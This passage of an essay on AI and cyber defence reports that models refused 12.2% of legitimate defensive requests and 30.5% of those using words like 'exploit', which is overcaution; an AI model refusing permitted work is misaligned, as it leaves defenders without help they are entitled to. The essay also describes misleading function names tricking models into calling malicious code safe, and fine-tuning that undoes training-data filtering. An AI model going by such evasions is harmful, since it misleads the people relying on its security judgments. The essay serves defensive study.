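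Misleading names can have a similar effect. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares how people and language models understand disguised code. When the names in a program suggested the wrong purpose, models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. An attacker could therefore give a malicious function a harmless name, and the model might produce a convincing explanation of why the program is safe. Models trained to reason step by step were harder to mislead.

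Neither study trained a model on altered code to harden it, so whether that would help is unknown. Unit 42's script detector caught more real phishing scripts after training on rewritten ones, but it was built only for that task.

Training on more text about attacks is probably not enough to prevent these errors, because the general models in these tests had presumably been trained on plenty of security text, and disguised code still misled them. Some remedies don't require offensive knowledge. For example, a defender could replace every name in a program with a neutral label before the model reads it, or give the model a sandbox report of what the program did. Neutral labels would also remove helpful names, and they wouldn't undo a compiler's changes to the structure of the code. But like the choice of features in a monotonic detector, they would remove something that attackers can easily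 change.

### A confined attacker and a released defender

Zhuo and colleagues propose to keep offensive ability in one AI agent and defensive ability in another:

1. Developers test each version of an offensive agent and decide from its measured ability where it may operate.
2. The agent attacks copies of real systems inside an isolated network, which logs every action and failure.
3. Developers distil the logs into defensive material, such as suggested patches and tests that check whether a repaired flaw has come back.
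4. They use this material to train or supervise agents that only detect attacks, find their causes and repair the damage. They release these agents and keep the offensive one confined.

In malware detection, the offensive agent would be the attack generator and the released agent would be the detector. The detector doesn't need the generator's abilities. Even after retraining on generated variants, the toy detector is just five weights and a threshold, which can't produce an attack. A filtered language model could serve as the detector, as long as somebody else ran the generator.

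The drawback of this separation is that a released defender has been trained only against attacks the confined offensive agent had already found. Because of capability drift, the offensive agent would have to keep looking for new attacks, and the defensive agents would need regular updates.

It may also be hard to separate the ability to defend from the ability to attack when the defender is a language model. Zhuo and colleagues expect defensive agents not to inherit an attacker's abilities, but they offer no experiment to support this. A model trained on logs detailed enough to show why an attack worked might also learn to repeat it. Patches and tests should reveal less, although a patch still shows where the flaw was. The risk is probably smallest for a simple classifier trained on labelled variants and largest for a model that has to explain new evasions, because explaining them requires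 the most detail.

### Restricted access in 2026

Developers can also leave offensive ability in a model and limit who may use it. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave twelve organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. The organisations could use it to defend their own and open-source software. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations.

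*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied public records of software flaws before and after the launch. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had no access, firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer to fix them. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.

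Much of that fall in the exploited share may reflect the larger number of disclosures. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the exploited share halves. Mosk found no change in the number exploited, so the results are better evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm than that attacks became rarer. The comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese firms follow different disclosure rules. Still, the study is good evidence that defenders can use offensive ability to find flaws, though it doesn't cover malware detection.

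Independent security researchers had no access to the model. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on the chosen firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software. This shift may have benefited firms that lacked the model, but restricted access still leaves a gap between the defenders a developer selects and everyone else.

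O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter its model's training data and then let trusted users connect the model to a database of the missing knowledge. For security, the database might contain malware reports and lists of changes that attackers can make. It would help the model judge samples and run known kinds of generator, but would be less useful for inventing changes that nobody has written down.

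The arrangement works only while the company controls the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can supply their own documents or train it further, and filtering alone may be easy to reverse. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, had to be trained on only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. That is a far weaker standard than O'Brien and colleagues used, since predicting medical text doesn't require expert knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi also used the model's main training to make it predict medical text badly, it needed about 20 times as many tokens to catch up, but it also lost more of its biology knowledge.

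Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a common alternative to filtering, but it too can hurt defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in which teams defended computer systems. All the requests were legitimate, but models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of similar requests without such words. A filtered model might need less refusal training, although the developers of Beam use both methods.

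Supporters of filtering can point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open-weight model, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company also argues that open models help organisations secure old software that rarely gets attention. On this view, filtering is a reasonable compromise because it gives many defenders a capable model while giving attackers somewhat less help.

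Attackers can use a different model, however. DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the filtered Kimi on Moonshot's own test of exploitation. Another Chinese developer, Z.ai, found its GLM-5.3 so good at exploiting flaws that it delayed releasing the weights, but by only two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If other open models keep their offensive ability, filtering one model mainly affects the people who choose to use it, including defenders.

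Governments may also restrict the tools that defenders use to generate attacks. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. Depending on its final wording, the ban could cover the attack generators that researchers use to harden detectors.
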